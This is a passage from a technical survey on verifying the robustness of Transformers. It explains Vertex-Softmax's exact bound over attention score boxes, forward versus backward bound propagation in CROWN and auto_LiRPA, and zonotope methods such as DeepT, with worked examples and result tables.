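Running times were about equal. The abstract gives the largest gain as 3.24 times, but the largest ratio of averages in this comparison is 2.91. If the program used the published formulas, some of these radii may be larger than can be proved with the planes. The original code is not public, according to Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, so this is hard to check. Fitting one plane to softmax as a whole is still workable, since the tangents to the curved bounds do this with a valid proof.

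### The exact minimum over the score box

The methods so far bound each attention weight regardless of how the network uses it. Vertex-Softmax, which Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi introduced in 2026, starts from the margin instead.

Suppose the verifier has already bounded the later layers, so that the margin is at least an affine function of the attention outputs. The contribution of one row of attention is then a weighted sum Σⱼ pⱼzⱼ, where zⱼ measures how much attention to position j helps the margin. It depends on the value vector at position j and may vary with the input. Attention weights are never negative, so replacing each zⱼ with its lowest possible value cⱼ can only lower the sum. What remains is to find

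min cᵀsoftmax(s) over all s in the score box.

Softmax relaxations give a lower bound on this number. Vertex-Softmax computes it exactly.

**Why the minimum is at a corner.** Write yⱼ = exp(sⱼ), so that yⱼ ranges between Lⱼ = exp(lⱼ) and Uⱼ = exp(uⱼ). The quantity to minimise becomes

R = Σⱼ cⱼyⱼ / Σⱼ yⱼ.

Fix every coordinate except yᵢ. With A for the rest of the numerator and B for the rest of the denominator,

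R = (cᵢyᵢ + A)/(yᵢ + B), and its derivative is (cᵢB − A)/(yᵢ + B)².

The sign of the derivative depends only on cᵢB − A, which doesn't contain yᵢ. So as yᵢ increases, R only rises, only falls or stays constant, and it reaches its minimum over the range of yᵢ at one of the two ends. The coordinates of any minimising point can therefore be moved to such an end one at a time without increasing R, and after K moves the point is a corner of the box.

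**Why K + 1 corners are enough.** A box with K coordinates has 2ᴷ corners, which is about a billion for a 30-word sentence. Let ρ be the minimum of R. Every allowed y satisfies R ≥ ρ, and multiplying by the positive denominator gives

Σⱼ (cⱼ − ρ)·yⱼ ≥ 0,

with equality where R reaches its minimum. The minimising y therefore also minimises this sum, in which each yⱼ has a term of its own. If cⱼ < ρ, the term is smallest when yⱼ = Uⱼ. If cⱼ > ρ, it is smallest when yⱼ = Lⱼ. If cⱼ = ρ, the term is zero and either end will do.

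The worst case puts as much attention as possible on positions whose coefficient is below the resulting average, ρ, and as little as possible on the rest. The value of ρ is unknown in advance, but once the coefficients are in ascending order, only the cutoff is left to find. With K positions, the cutoff can fall in K + 1 places, so a 30-word sentence has 31 candidates to check.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi note that the corner property of such ratios is classical. *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (Qin, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2019) rearranges the ratio in the same way, but then relaxes the exponentials with chords and tangents. The reduction to K + 1 candidates and its use in a verifier for attention are new.

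The algorithm is short:

1. Sort the positions so that c₁ ≤ c₂ ≤ … ≤ c_K.
2. Subtract the largest upper score bound from all the score bounds. This multiplies every yⱼ by the same factor, which leaves R unchanged and prevents overflow.
3. Compute Lⱼ and Uⱼ.
4. For each m from 0 to K, compute R with the upper ends at the first m positions and the lower ends at the others.
5. Return the smallest of these K + 1 values.

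With running totals of Uⱼ, cⱼUⱼ, Lⱼ and cⱼLⱼ, computing each candidate takes a single division, so sorting takes the most time and the total time grows as K log K. Applying the algorithm to −c and changing the sign of the result gives an upper bound.

With three positions, let every score lie in [0, log 3], so that every yⱼ lies in [1, 3], and let c = (0, 1, 5).

| Positions at their upper end | y | R |
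| --- | --- | --- |
| None | (1, 1, 1) | 6/3 = 2 |
| First | (3, 1, 1) | 6/5 = 1.2 |
| First two | (3, 3, 1) | 8/7 ≈ 1.143 |
| All | (3, 3, 3) | 18/9 = 2 |

The minimum of the weighted sum is 1.143. Bounding each weight separately gives every weight a minimum of 1/7, so the lower bound on the sum is (0 + 1 + 5)/7 ≈ 0.857. This bound is lower because it sets all three weights to 1/7 at once, even though the weights must sum to 1.

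**The two-token example.** The output is p₁·x + p₂·1, with both scores in [−1, 1]. The value x can be as low as −1 and the other value is always 1, so c = (−1, 1). The candidates are:

- neither position at its upper end: (−0.368 + 0.368)/0.736 = 0;
- only the first: (−2.718 + 0.368)/3.086 = −0.762;
- both: (−2.718 + 2.718)/5.437 = 0.

The output is therefore at least −0.762. Both values are at most 1, so their weighted average is also at most 1, whatever the attention weights are. This gives [−0.762, 1], the true output range. Interval bounds with the rewritten softmax gave [−0.762, 1.762].

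### What the optimality theorem leaves out

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also prove that no sound method can give a tighter lower bound from c and the score intervals alone. This follows from exactness, because some point in the score box attains the minimum. Any improvement must use information that the verifier discarded before this step.

One such piece of information is how the scores vary together. Suppose the values in the two-token example are fixed at 1 and 0, so that the output is p₁. The true minimum is 0.438, but Vertex-Softmax returns 0.119, from the corner s₁ = −1, s₂ = 1. No input reaches that corner, since s₁ = x² is never negative. The result in the original example was exact partly because x = −1 happens to reach the worst corner there, s₁ = 1, s₂ = −1.

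Vertex-Softmax also loses the link between scores and values. With values x and 0, the output is p₁·x, and Vertex-Softmax returns the same upper bound as intervals, 0.881 instead of 0.5. In the tests described earlier, losing this link was the larger of the two losses in a single row of attention.

The method also loosens the bound by minimising each row of each head separately and adding the results, because the worst input for one row may be harmless for another. On tiny problems with two rows, minimising the rows separately lowered the final bound by 0.151 on average, while treating the scores as independent lowered it by 0.228.

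Vertex-Softmax also returns a single number rather than an affine function of the input x. The residual connection adds x back to the attention output, but the verifier has to minimise that part separately, so the two can't cancel. A looser affine bound on attention that keeps x can therefore give a tighter final bound. For full encoder blocks, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi therefore use what they call a hybrid verifier, which computes both the CROWN bound and the Vertex-Softmax bound for each rival class and keeps the higher one.

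### Certified rates

All methods can start from identical score boxes on randomly generated attention problems, so the comparison isolates the softmax step. The table gives the average lower bound on the margin over 600 problems for each length. The GaLileo column comes from a reimplementation by Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, who ran it only on short rows.

| Positions | Log-sum-exp | GaLileo | Vertex-Softmax |
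| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | −0.270 | −0.216 | −0.202 |
| 8 | −0.428 | −0.362 | −0.337 |
| 16 | −0.539 | −0.460 | −0.428 |
| 128 | −0.667 | not run | −0.532 |

Exact bounds give a consistent but moderate gain here. Most of these problems remain uncertified with every method, and none is certified at 32 or more positions, because the score boxes themselves are too loose.

The gains are much larger on trained image classifiers, where the baseline is CROWN with an ordinary affine relaxation of softmax. The first models have one attention layer followed by a linear classifier. These models split each MNIST image into 16 or 49 patches, with one token per patch. ε limits the change to each pixel. The rates cover only images that the model classifies correctly.

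| Task | ε | CROWN | With Vertex-Softmax |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 or 1, 16 tokens | 0.02 | 73.8% | 91.6% |
| 0 or 1, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| 0 or 1, 16 tokens | 0.05 | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| 0 or 1, 49 tokens | 0.02 | 84.0% | 97.2% |
| 0 or 1, 49 tokens | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| Ten digits, 16 tokens | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| Ten digits, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |

The advantage of Vertex-Softmax over CROWN grows with the perturbation until both methods start to fail. At ε = 0.05, the average CROWN bound on the margin is −74.5, compared with −2.1 for Vertex-Softmax. An affine relaxation of softmax, unlike an exact minimum, can go far outside the range that attention weights can reach. The 49-token figures come from only two training runs, but the gain was large in both.

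With ten classes, a certificate requires nine positive margins instead of one, and both methods have low certification rates. The increase from 3.3% to 12.9% is nearly fourfold, but about seven in eight correctly classified images still have no certificate.

The next experiments use a full block, with a residual connection and a feedforward part after the attention layer. Here the rates are fractions of all test images, so they cannot exceed the model's accuracy.

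| Dataset and hidden size | Accuracy | ε | CROWN | Hybrid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fashion-MNIST, 32 | 70.8% | 0.01 | 45.6% | 48.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 32 | 70.8% | 0.02 | 5.6% | 14.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 32 | 70.8% | 0.03 | 0.0% | 5.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 16 | 67.2% | 0.02 | 9.6% | 25.2% |
| CIFAR-10 in grey, 32 | 34.6% | 0.01 | 0.4% | 2.6% |

Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing, and CIFAR-10 contains small photographs of animals and vehicles. The hybrid can't do worse than CROWN, since CROWN's bound is one of its two options. At ε = 0.02 on the first Fashion-MNIST model, the hybrid improved the bound for 99.7% of the correctly classified images.

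A fairer comparison is with α-CROWN, a version of CROWN that tunes the slopes of its lines by gradient descent. On small attention blocks with four tokens and 16 coordinates, both methods reached 74.2% at ε = 0.03, and Vertex-Softmax led by 62.5% to 50.0% at ε = 0.05. With a residual connection, α-CROWN led by 41.0% to 33.7% at ε = 0.03, but Vertex-Softmax led by 16.3% to 6.7% at ε = 0.05. This fits the trade-off between the two methods, because tuned affine bounds keep the link to the input, which helps most when the score boxes are small. Vertex-Softmax took 0.03 to 0.07 seconds per problem in these tests, and α-CROWN took 1.5 to 3.7 seconds.

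In a full block, the hybrid is no longer faster. On MNIST, it needed 1.13 seconds per image, compared with 0.11 seconds for plain CROWN. Sorting and comparing the candidates took only about 0.0002 seconds of the hybrid's time, and nearly all the rest went into computing the score ranges and the coefficients c. All of these models have a single block and no layer normalisation, so the experiments don't show how much of the gain remains in a deeper Transformer.

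## Carrying bounds across positions: forward, backward or both

The planes for products and the bounds for softmax each relate one operation to its immediate inputs. To certify robustness, the verifier needs a bound on the margin in terms of the perturbed embeddings, so it has to chain these bounds through every sub-layer (a single step of the network, such as a linear map, a ReLU or the attention scores). It can work back from the margin to the input, as CROWN does, or forward from the input. Both orders are sound and use the same planes, but they differ a lot in how much computation they need and how tight the resulting bounds are.

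### Why going backward is expensive

A single backward pass from the margin takes little computation, even through attention. The margin is one number, so the verifier carries one coefficient for each neuron in the current sub-layer. For a 30-word sentence with 256 coordinates per word, that is 7,680 coefficients.

CROWN needs a lot of computation because it runs a separate backward pass from each sub-layer to find the ranges that the lines and planes require. Each of these passes starts from thousands of neurons instead of one.

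Shi and colleagues count the coefficient matrices needed to carry bounds backward. To bound the neurons of one sub-layer at position i, the verifier rewrites them in terms of an earlier sub-layer, with one matrix for each position k that they depend on. In the feedforward part, k can only be i, but once the pass crosses an attention layer, k can be any of the n positions. With m sub-layers, there are about m² pairs of sub-layers and n² pairs of positions, so the total is O(m²n²) matrices. Perturbing only one word doesn't reduce the total much, because every position varies after the first attention layer.

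Forward propagation avoids these pairs. It expresses each neuron's bounds as affine functions of the perturbed embeddings and updates them one sub-layer at a time. The other embeddings are constants, so they need no coefficients. This takes one matrix for each sub-layer and position, or O(mn) matrices in total.

### What going forward loses

Suppose each neuron hᵢ already has a lower and an upper affine bound in terms of the input, and the next sub-layer computes y = Wh + b. Forward propagation applies the substitution rule straight away, choosing between the two bounds on each hᵢ by the sign of its weight. Subtracting the lower coefficients of y from the upper ones gives

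gap in the coefficients of y = |W| · (gap in the coefficients of h),

where |W| again holds the absolute values of the weights. A gap between the two bounds on h can therefore only add up, even where the weights have opposite signs.

In a backward pass, the coefficients on y multiply W with its signs intact. All the paths from a neuron to the margin are added together before the verifier decides whether that neuron needs its lower or its upper line, so positive and negative contributions can cancel. Shi and colleagues give this difference between |W| and W as the reason why backward bounds tend to be tighter. (Their printed formula for the forward gap also multiplies by the difference between the upper and lower slopes of the activation function. This can't be right in general, since a ReLU whose input is always positive has two equal slopes, and the formula would then make any earlier gap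 vanish. The factor |W| comes from the linear step alone and is correct.)

This resembles the growth of intervals but starts later. Forward propagation is exact for any linear layers at the start of a network, because the lower and upper bounds are the same there. The first relaxation separates the bounds, and |W| only widens the gap after that.

A network with one input and two hidden layers is enough to see the effect. Let x lie in [−3, 1], and let

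h = ReLU(x), y₁ = ReLU(2h), y₂ = ReLU(h), margin = y₁ − y₂ + ½.

Since h is never negative, the second layer's ReLUs change nothing, and the margin is h + ½, with a true minimum of ½. The range of x includes both negative and positive values, so the verifier bounds h below by 0 and above by ¼(x + 3).

- Going forward, it first bounds the second layer: y₁ ≥ 0 and y₂ ≤ ¼(x + 3). The margin is then at least ½ − ¼(x + 3), which falls to −½ at x = 1. The proof fails.
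- Going backward, it first collects the coefficients on h, which are 2 from y₁ and −1 from y₂. Their sum is 1, so h needs only its lower line, and the margin is at least 0 + ½ = ½. The proof succeeds.

The forward version uses h's lower line for y₁ and its upper line for y₂ at the same time. This multiplies the gap between the lines by 2 + 1 = 3, whereas the backward version multiplies it by 2 − 1 = 1. Interval propagation also gives −½ here, so the forward bound's extra coefficients don't make it any tighter.

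*Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) works through a slightly larger network, with two neurons in each of two hidden layers. The lower bound on the output is −56 with intervals, −56 going forward and −42 going backward, while the true minimum is −33. One neuron in the first hidden layer reaches the output along two paths, with coefficients −3.5 and 2. The backward pass adds these to get −1.5 before it replaces the neuron with a line.

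### The mixed order

Shi and colleagues combine the two orders. Their method goes forward inside attention, where going backward would need coefficients for every pair of positions, and backward everywhere else, where positions don't mix. It works through the network from the first sub-layer to the last:

1. For a sub-layer outside attention, start from its neurons and go backward, one sub-layer at a time, until reaching the output of the nearest earlier attention layer. All the coefficients stay at the same position on the way.
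2. Replace each of that attention layer's outputs with its stored affine bound, using the lower or the upper one according to the sign of the coefficient. These stored bounds are already in terms of the perturbed embeddings, so the pass skips everything before that attention layer.
3. Turn the result into a range with the dual-norm step.
4. At the next attention layer, compute bounds on the queries, keys and values in the same way, but keep their affine bounds as well as their ranges.
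5. Go forward through the attention layer. Use the ranges to choose planes for the products of queries and keys, and insert the stored affine bounds to get affine bounds on the scores. Continue through the exponentials, their sum, the division and the weighted sum of the values.
6. Store the affine bounds on the attention outputs, and return to step 1.

For neurons before the first attention layer, the backward pass runs to the input. The method bounds the margin, which is the last neuron, like any other neuron outside attention.

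No backward pass crosses an attention layer, so the backward part needs only O(m²n) matrices. The forward part adds O(mn), which is smaller. The last column gives the counts for 30 positions and 30 sub-layers, leaving out constant factors:

| Order | Coefficient matrices | n = 30, m = 30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forward | O(mn) | 900 |
| Mixed | O(m²n) | 27,000 |
| Backward | O(m²n²) | 810,000 |

These counts assume that few words change. A forward matrix has one block of columns for each perturbed position, so t perturbed positions make it t times as wide, and the mixed order needs about m²n + mnt blocks. If t = 1, the backward order needs nearly n times as many blocks. If every word can change, t = n and the forward part grows with the square of the sentence length, as the backward count does. The saving is then less than a factor of m, however long the sentence gets.

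The mixed order also prevents some relaxation errors from cancelling. If a later sub-layer subtracts one attention output from another, any error they share remains, because step 2 bounds each output separately. A fully backward pass would merge their coefficients inside the attention layer, so the shared error could cancel.

### How much the order matters in practice

Shi and colleagues tested all three orders on models with a quarter of the hidden size of their main models, because the fully backward version required too much computation at the larger size. They perturbed one word at a time and ran the tests on an NVIDIA TITAN X GPU. The table gives average certified radii, with computing times in seconds in brackets.

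| Dataset and norm | Forward | Backward | Mixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yelp, ℓ₁ | 2.173 (12.6) | 3.737 (141.4) | 3.729 (24.0) |
| Yelp, ℓ₂ | 0.599 (12.4) | 0.947 (140.4) | 0.946 (26.0) |
| Yelp, ℓ∞ | 0.084 (12.6) | 0.136 (143.9) | 0.136 (26.4) |
| SST, ℓ₁ | 1.592 (13.7) | 1.961 (177.6) | 1.961 (26.5) |
| SST, ℓ₂ | 0.366 (12.6) | 0.439 (178.8) | 0.439 (24.3) |
| SST, ℓ∞ | 0.050 (14.6) | 0.061 (181.3) | 0.061 (24.3) |

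The mixed order takes between a seventh and a fifth of the time that the fully backward order does, and its average radius is never more than about 0.2% smaller. Going forward throughout takes half as long as the mixed order but reduces the radius by roughly 40% on Yelp and 20% on SST.

It is less clear that this holds for deep networks. The paper doesn't state how many layers the reduced models have, but their SST radii are close to those of the main one-layer model (0.439 against 0.454 for ℓ₂), so the reduced models may well be shallow. In a network with one attention layer, the mixed order can lose cancellation in only one place. In a deeper network, the bounds stored at one attention layer are used to compute the bounds for the next, so I expect the losses to build up.

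The indirect evidence on this is hard to interpret. *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* reports average radii 28 times as large as those of the previous state of the art, using a different kind of bound. Huang and colleagues write that the same method gives no better verification results than backward propagation but is notably more efficient. Both statements could be true if the 28-fold gain was over the mixed order in deep networks and the later comparison was with a fully backward pass.

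### Bound propagation on any network

Shi and colleagues derived their propagation rules by hand for one architecture. Other researchers had done the same for residual, recurrent and graph networks, writing separate code for each. Xu and colleagues replaced these architecture-specific methods with one algorithm for any network that can be written as a computational graph, in which each node is an operation and each edge carries its result to a later operation. They released it as auto_LiRPA, a library for the deep-learning framework PyTorch.

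Each type of operation has a forward rule, which turns affine bounds on its inputs into affine bounds on its output, and a backward rule, which turns coefficients on its output into coefficients on its inputs. For a product of two varying quantities, both rules use the planes of Shi and colleagues. The library applies the rules in the right order, much as PyTorch does when it computes gradients.

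The order matters because a residual connection sends a value h both into a sub-layer and around it, so a backward pass reaches h along two paths. The algorithm counts how many later operations use each node and processes the node only after all of them have returned their coefficients. Suppose the path around the sub-layer returns a coefficient of 1 and the path through it returns −0.8. The algorithm adds them and continues with 0.2. Handling the two paths separately would use h's lower bound for one and its upper bound for the other, with a total absolute weight of 1.8.

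The order then becomes a setting, and the intermediate ranges can be computed in a different order from the final bound on the margin. Xu and colleagues compare the running times as follows, where r is the time for one ordinary pass through the network, D_x is the number of perturbed input coordinates, D_y is the number of outputs to bound, and N is the number of neurons that need bounds.

| Method | Intermediate ranges | Final bound | Time grows as |
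| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBP | Intervals | Intervals | r |
| IBP+Backward | Intervals | Backward | D_y·r |
| Forward | Forward | Forward | D_x·r |
| Forward+Backward | Forward | Backward | D_x·r |
| Backward (CROWN) | Backward | Backward | N·r |

The fourth row assumes that D_y is much smaller than D_x, as it usually is for a classifier. With one perturbed word of 256 coordinates and two classes, D_x is 256 and D_y is 1. N is far larger. In one layer of the main models of Shi and colleagues, a 30-word sentence has 23,040 query, key and value coordinates, 3,600 scores and 15,360 ReLU inputs, for a total of 42,000 neurons, not counting the steps inside softmax.

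Unlike the mixed order of Shi and colleagues, Forward+Backward computes all the intermediate ranges by going forward, in the feedforward parts as well as in attention. It then runs one backward pass from the margin through the entire network, including every attention layer. This pass is practical even through attention because it starts from so few outputs.

### Synonym budgets

The final step of an affine bound can also take into account a limit on how many words may change, which boxes can't express. An affine function of the embeddings is a sum with one term for each word. Xu and colleagues find its minimum over all texts with at most δ synonym substitutions by filling in a table of the lowest value for the first i words when j of them have changed. Equivalently, one can find the substitution that lowers the sum most at each position, then apply the δ substitutions with the largest reductions.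 If the largest reductions at three positions are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3, two substitutions can lower the bound by 0.7.

They tested this on an ordinarily trained Transformer that classifies 82.0% of SST-2 reviews correctly. The table gives the percentage of reviews for which each method proved that the classification stays correct under every permitted substitution.

| Words replaced, at most | IBP | Forward | Forward+Backward |
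| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.6 | 60.6 | 65.0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 47.1 | 51.2 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 40.5 | 44.5 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 36.8 | 41.3 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 35.6 | 39.2 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 35.0 | 38.7 |

Switching from intervals to affine bounds produces nearly all of the gain. The final backward pass adds about four percentage points more, so losing cancellation in the forward pass has a real but moderate effect in this test. Enumeration would give exact answers for one or two substitutions, so the lower rows are more useful.

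The same methods failed on an LSTM with 84.9% accuracy. Intervals certified 0.6% of reviews, and both affine methods certified none. They probably failed because a bound passes through many more nonlinear steps in a recurrent network. Xu and colleagues got useful certificates for LSTMs only by training on the bounds, which they computed with IBP+Backward.

### Memory and long inputs

The short program in auto_LiRPA's *Quick Start* wraps an existing PyTorch model, attaches a perturbation set to its input and computes the bounds with one function call. *API Usage* lists nine methods for that call, including the five in the table above, versions that optimise the relaxations, and "dynamic" forward methods that can introduce new input variables at nonlinear steps. None alternates between forward and backward at each attention layer as Shi and colleagues' method does.

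A user can partly achieve this by supplying ranges for chosen layers, which the library uses without recomputing. The library can also take earlier ranges as a reference, compute new ones and keep the tighter of the two. This is useful when searching for the certified radius, because the ranges from a failed query at a large ε remain sound at a smaller ε.

Memory is the harder limit. In forward mode, auto_LiRPA stores coefficients for every neuron on every perturbed input coordinate. Attention makes this expensive because each head has n² scores, and each score needs a lower and an upper affine bound. For one perturbed word of 256 coordinates, with four bytes per number, the scores of a single head take:

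| Tokens | Scores per head | Memory, one word perturbed | Memory, all words perturbed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 900 | 1.8 MB | 55 MB |
| 128 | 16,384 | 34 MB | 4.3 GB |
| 512 | 262,144 | 537 MB | 275 GB |

Memory grows with the square of the input length when one word is perturbed, and with the cube when all words are. For heads with 64 coordinates, a verifier that stored every product separately before adding them into scores would need 64 times as much memory.

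The options in auto_LiRPA's *Bound Options* mostly trade tightness for memory:

- For interval bounds on a product of two perturbed matrices, the setting "economic" avoids expanding every individual multiplication. At 512 tokens, that is 16.8 million multiplications per head for the scores alone.
- When the library optimises the slopes of its relaxations, each intermediate neuron normally gets its own set of slopes for its backward pass. Neurons in the same layer can share one set instead, which saves memory on very large models and gives slightly looser bounds.
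- By default, the optimiser improves only the bounds of the last layer and leaves the intermediate ranges fixed.

The *Faith* framework also speeds up Transformer verification by making better use of GPUs. It identifies which parts of the computation produce bounds, merges GPU operations that would otherwise run separately, and tunes the resulting code to the hardware. This helps because many verification operations spend more time moving data than doing arithmetic. But faster code doesn't change how the number of coefficients grows with the length of the text.

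So far, published tests have mostly used short inputs and small models. Shi and colleagues used sentences of at most 32 tokens when perturbing one word and at most 16 when perturbing two. In 2026, Huang and colleagues tested models with no more than three layers, citing the limits of current verification techniques and of their GPUs. Their algorithm's running time grows with the square of the number of neurons.

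## Zonotopes: tracking shared noise terms instead of planes

In forward propagation, later layers can only widen the gap that a relaxation opens between a neuron's lower and upper bounds. A zonotope represents the relaxation error as a separate variable, so the error can cancel if a later layer adds it once and subtracts it once.

### Noise terms that several neurons share

A zonotope writes each neuron as a centre plus weighted noise terms,

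zᵢ = cᵢ + gᵢ₁η₁ + gᵢ₂η₂ + … + gᵢ_Eη_E,

where each noise term ηₖ can be any number in [−1, 1]. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes this as a sequence of affine forms with common generators, the generators being the columns of weights gᵢₖ. The noise terms belong to the whole network, so η₁ has the same value in every neuron that contains it. The range of one neuron is cᵢ ± Σₖ|gᵢₖ|. If each neuron had only a private noise term, the zonotope would be a box and the method would be interval propagation.

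Zonotopes pass through linear layers with no loss of precision. As *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) sets out, a layer Wz + b turns the centre c into Wc + b and the weight matrix G into WG. This keeps the signs in W, as a backward pass does.

A nonlinear step adds a new noise term. For a ReLU, the verifier encloses the graph between two parallel lines. It multiplies the old noise terms by the lines' slope, and the new term covers the distance between the lines.

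The small network from the previous section shows the benefit. There x lies in [−3, 1], h = ReLU(x), and the margin is ReLU(2h) − ReLU(h) + ½. With slope 0, h becomes ½ + ½η. The second layer's inputs are then never negative, so its ReLUs change nothing, and

margin = (1 + η) − (½ + ½η) + ½ = 1 + ½η.

This is at least ½, the true minimum. Forward propagation and intervals both gave −½.

The bound depends on choosing the right slope, though. Minimising the area between the lines gives a slope of ¼, which lets h fall to −¾ and lowers the bound on the margin to −0.36. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, notes that richer sets than boxes allow many rules of this kind, that none is better than all the others, and that it is hard to predict which will do well. Zonotopes also have less freedom here than CROWN, which can give its upper and lower lines different slopes.

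### The two-token example again

The first token, x in [−1, 1], is itself a noise term. Its score with itself, x², lies in [0, 1], so it becomes ½ + ½η₁ with a new term η₁. The other score is x, and the difference between them is

s₁ − s₂ = ½ − x + ½η₁,

which lies in [−1, 2]. Intervals gave [−2, 2]. The best mixture of planes also reached −1, but only after tuning, and the standard plane L₁ gave −4.

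With two tokens, softmax is a sigmoid of this difference. Two parallel lines of slope 0.105 enclose the sigmoid on [−1, 2] and add a second term:

p₁ = 0.575 − 0.105x + 0.052η₁ + 0.148η₂.

Multiplying by x adds a third. With p₂ = 1 − p₁, the first token's output is

0.373 + 0.680x − 0.052η₁ − 0.148η₂ + 0.253η₃.

The same steps for the second token give 0.743 + 0.205x, plus noise terms of its own with a total weight of 0.223.

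| Quantity | True range | Intervals, softmax rewritten | Zonotope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| s₁ − s₂ | [−0.25, 2] | [−2, 2] | [−1, 2] |
| p₁ | [0.438, 0.881] | [0.119, 0.881] | [0.269, 0.881] |
| First output | [−0.762, 1] | [−0.762, 1.762] | [−0.762, 1.507] |
| Second output | [0.722, 1] | [0, 1.381] | [0.315, 1.171] |
| First output minus second | [−1.523, 0] | [−2.143, 1.762] | [−1.523, 0.783] |

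The last row shows how a zonotope handles cross-position dependency. Subtracting the two zonotope ranges as plain intervals would give [−1.933, 1.192], but both outputs contain x, so 0.205x cancels and the lower bound becomes exact. On the first output alone, the well-chosen plane U₁ gave a tighter upper bound (1) than the zonotope (1.507).

### A fast and a precise bound on products

Suppose a query coordinate is a₀ + Σaₖηₖ and a key coordinate is b₀ + Σbₖηₖ. Their product is

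a₀b₀ + Σ(a₀bₖ + b₀aₖ)ηₖ + (Σaₖηₖ)(Σbₖηₖ).

Everything before the last term already has the form of a zonotope. The last term is quadratic in the noise, and there are two natural ways to bound it:

- The fast way multiplies the two ranges. The term lies within ±(Σ|aₖ|)(Σ|bₖ|), and the computation grows in proportion to the number of noise terms E.
- The precise way multiplies out the brackets and collects the coefficient of each pair of noise terms. Squares lie in [0, 1] and products of different terms lie in [−1, 1]. This takes about E² steps.

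For x·x, the fast way gives [−1, 1], which makes the bound on the score difference no tighter than with intervals. The calculation above used the precise way. The upper bounds on the product for the earlier example, with q = 2 + x and k = 1 − x, are as follows.

| Method | Upper bound on qk |
| --- | --- |
| Intervals | 6 |
| Fixed plane U₁ | 4 |
| Zonotope, fast | 4 |
| Best mixture of planes | 3 |
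| Zonotope, precise | 3 |
| True maximum | 2.25 |

The precise method can bound a whole attention score more tightly than even tuned planes can. Let the query be (η₁, η₂) and the key (η₂, −η₁). Their dot product is η₁η₂ − η₂η₁ = 0 for all values of the noise terms. The precise method gets exactly 0 because it collects the coefficients of η₁η₂ before bounding. Planes bound each of the two products separately, and no mixture of them gives a range narrower than [−2, 2].

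A verifier could also keep every product of noise terms as a new noise term, but the number of terms grows quickly. *Matrix Zonotopic Attention* (2026), which uses zonotopes to design a network rather than verify one, gives a count of up to h + L + Lh noise terms (generators) for the product of two sets that have h and L of them. If each set has 256, the product can have up to 66,048.

### DeepT

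DeepT, the method of *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021), applies zonotopes to Transformers. Its main new idea is the multi-norm zonotope, which represents ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ balls without first enclosing them in boxes. Each neuron has the form

zᵢ = cᵢ + aᵢ·φ + gᵢ·η, with ‖φ‖_p ≤ 1 and every ηₖ in [−1, 1].

The vector φ holds the perturbation of the embedding, and a single norm bound limits all its coordinates together. The terms in η come from relaxations and vary independently. The neuron's range is cᵢ ± (‖aᵢ‖_q + Σₖ|gᵢₖ|), where q is again the index of the dual norm. With 256 coordinates, replacing an ℓ₂ ball with the box that encloses it can make a neuron's range up to 16 times too wide, and replacing an ℓ₁ ball can make it up to 256 times too wide.

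DeepT relaxes the exponentials and the reciprocal in the rewritten softmax one after the other. *Scaling Hybrid Constrained Zonotopes with Optimisation* (Winninger, Urban and Wei, 2025) bounds such steps with two parallel lines, one tangent to the graph at a point t and the other passing through an end of the graph. To keep the results from going negative, t must be at most l + 1 for the exponential and at least u/2 for the reciprocal.

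This chain gives loose bounds on wide input ranges. In the two-token example, it bounds p₁ in [0.037, 1.00] and the first output in [−1.00, 1.86], which is looser than the interval bounds with softmax rewritten. If x lies in [−0.1, 0.1] instead, the chain gives an output range of width 0.159, compared with 0.160 for those interval bounds and a true width of 0.150. A single sigmoid step gives a width of 0.155.

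Relaxing each weight separately also allows the weights to sum to something other than 1. In the two-token example, relaxing p₂ on its own would add a term η₂′, and the weights would sum to 1 + 0.148(η₂ + η₂′). A verifier can set this sum to 1 and solve for one of the terms. Here this gives η₂′ = −η₂, which is the same as setting p₂ = 1 − p₁.

**Limiting the number of noise terms.** If every score, attention weight and attention output adds one noise term, as does every ReLU whose input range includes both signs, then one layer of the main models of Shi and colleagues adds at most about 30,000 terms for a 30-word sentence: 3,600 from scores, 3,600 from attention weights, 7,680 from attention outputs and up to 15,360 from ReLUs. After 12 such layers, the coefficients of these terms for a single sub-layer of 7,680 neurons would take up about 11 GB.

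DeepT limits memory use by reducing the number of noise terms, as Zhang and colleagues note in *GaLileo*. A common method is to rank the terms by total absolute weight, keep the largest, and replace the rest in each neuron with one new term private to that neuron, whose weight is the sum of their absolute weights. The new set contains the old one, so the bounds stay sound. But private terms from different neurons can't cancel each other. If two neurons both equal η₁ + 0.1η₂, their difference is zero. After η₂ is replaced, the difference can be anything in [−0.2, 0.2].

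According to eth-sri's *DeepT* code repository, the experiments that use only the DeepT-Fast variant and its baseline need a GPU with 11 GB of memory, and reproducing everything needs 24 GB. Like Shi and colleagues' method, DeepT certifies Transformers whose layer normalisation omits division by the standard deviation.

### Synonyms at every position

DeepT was also the first method to certify Transformers on long sequences in which each word can be replaced by any of its synonyms. *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* reports a high success rate on sequences for which checking every combination of synonyms would take 100 to 1,000 times as long as certification.

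That ratio depends heavily on which sentences are tested. With eight synonyms per word, each additional word multiplies the number of combinations by nine, so a difference of two words changes the ratio by a factor of 81. For the median film review of Jia and colleagues, the ratio would be enormous, but a proof would also be much harder because far more words vary.

Zonotopes can describe some synonym sets more closely than boxes. If a word has a single synonym, one noise term can describe the line segment between the two embeddings. The smallest box around the same two points generally needs a separate noise term for each of the 256 coordinates, and it contains many vectors far from the segment.

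### Two claims about DeepT's precision

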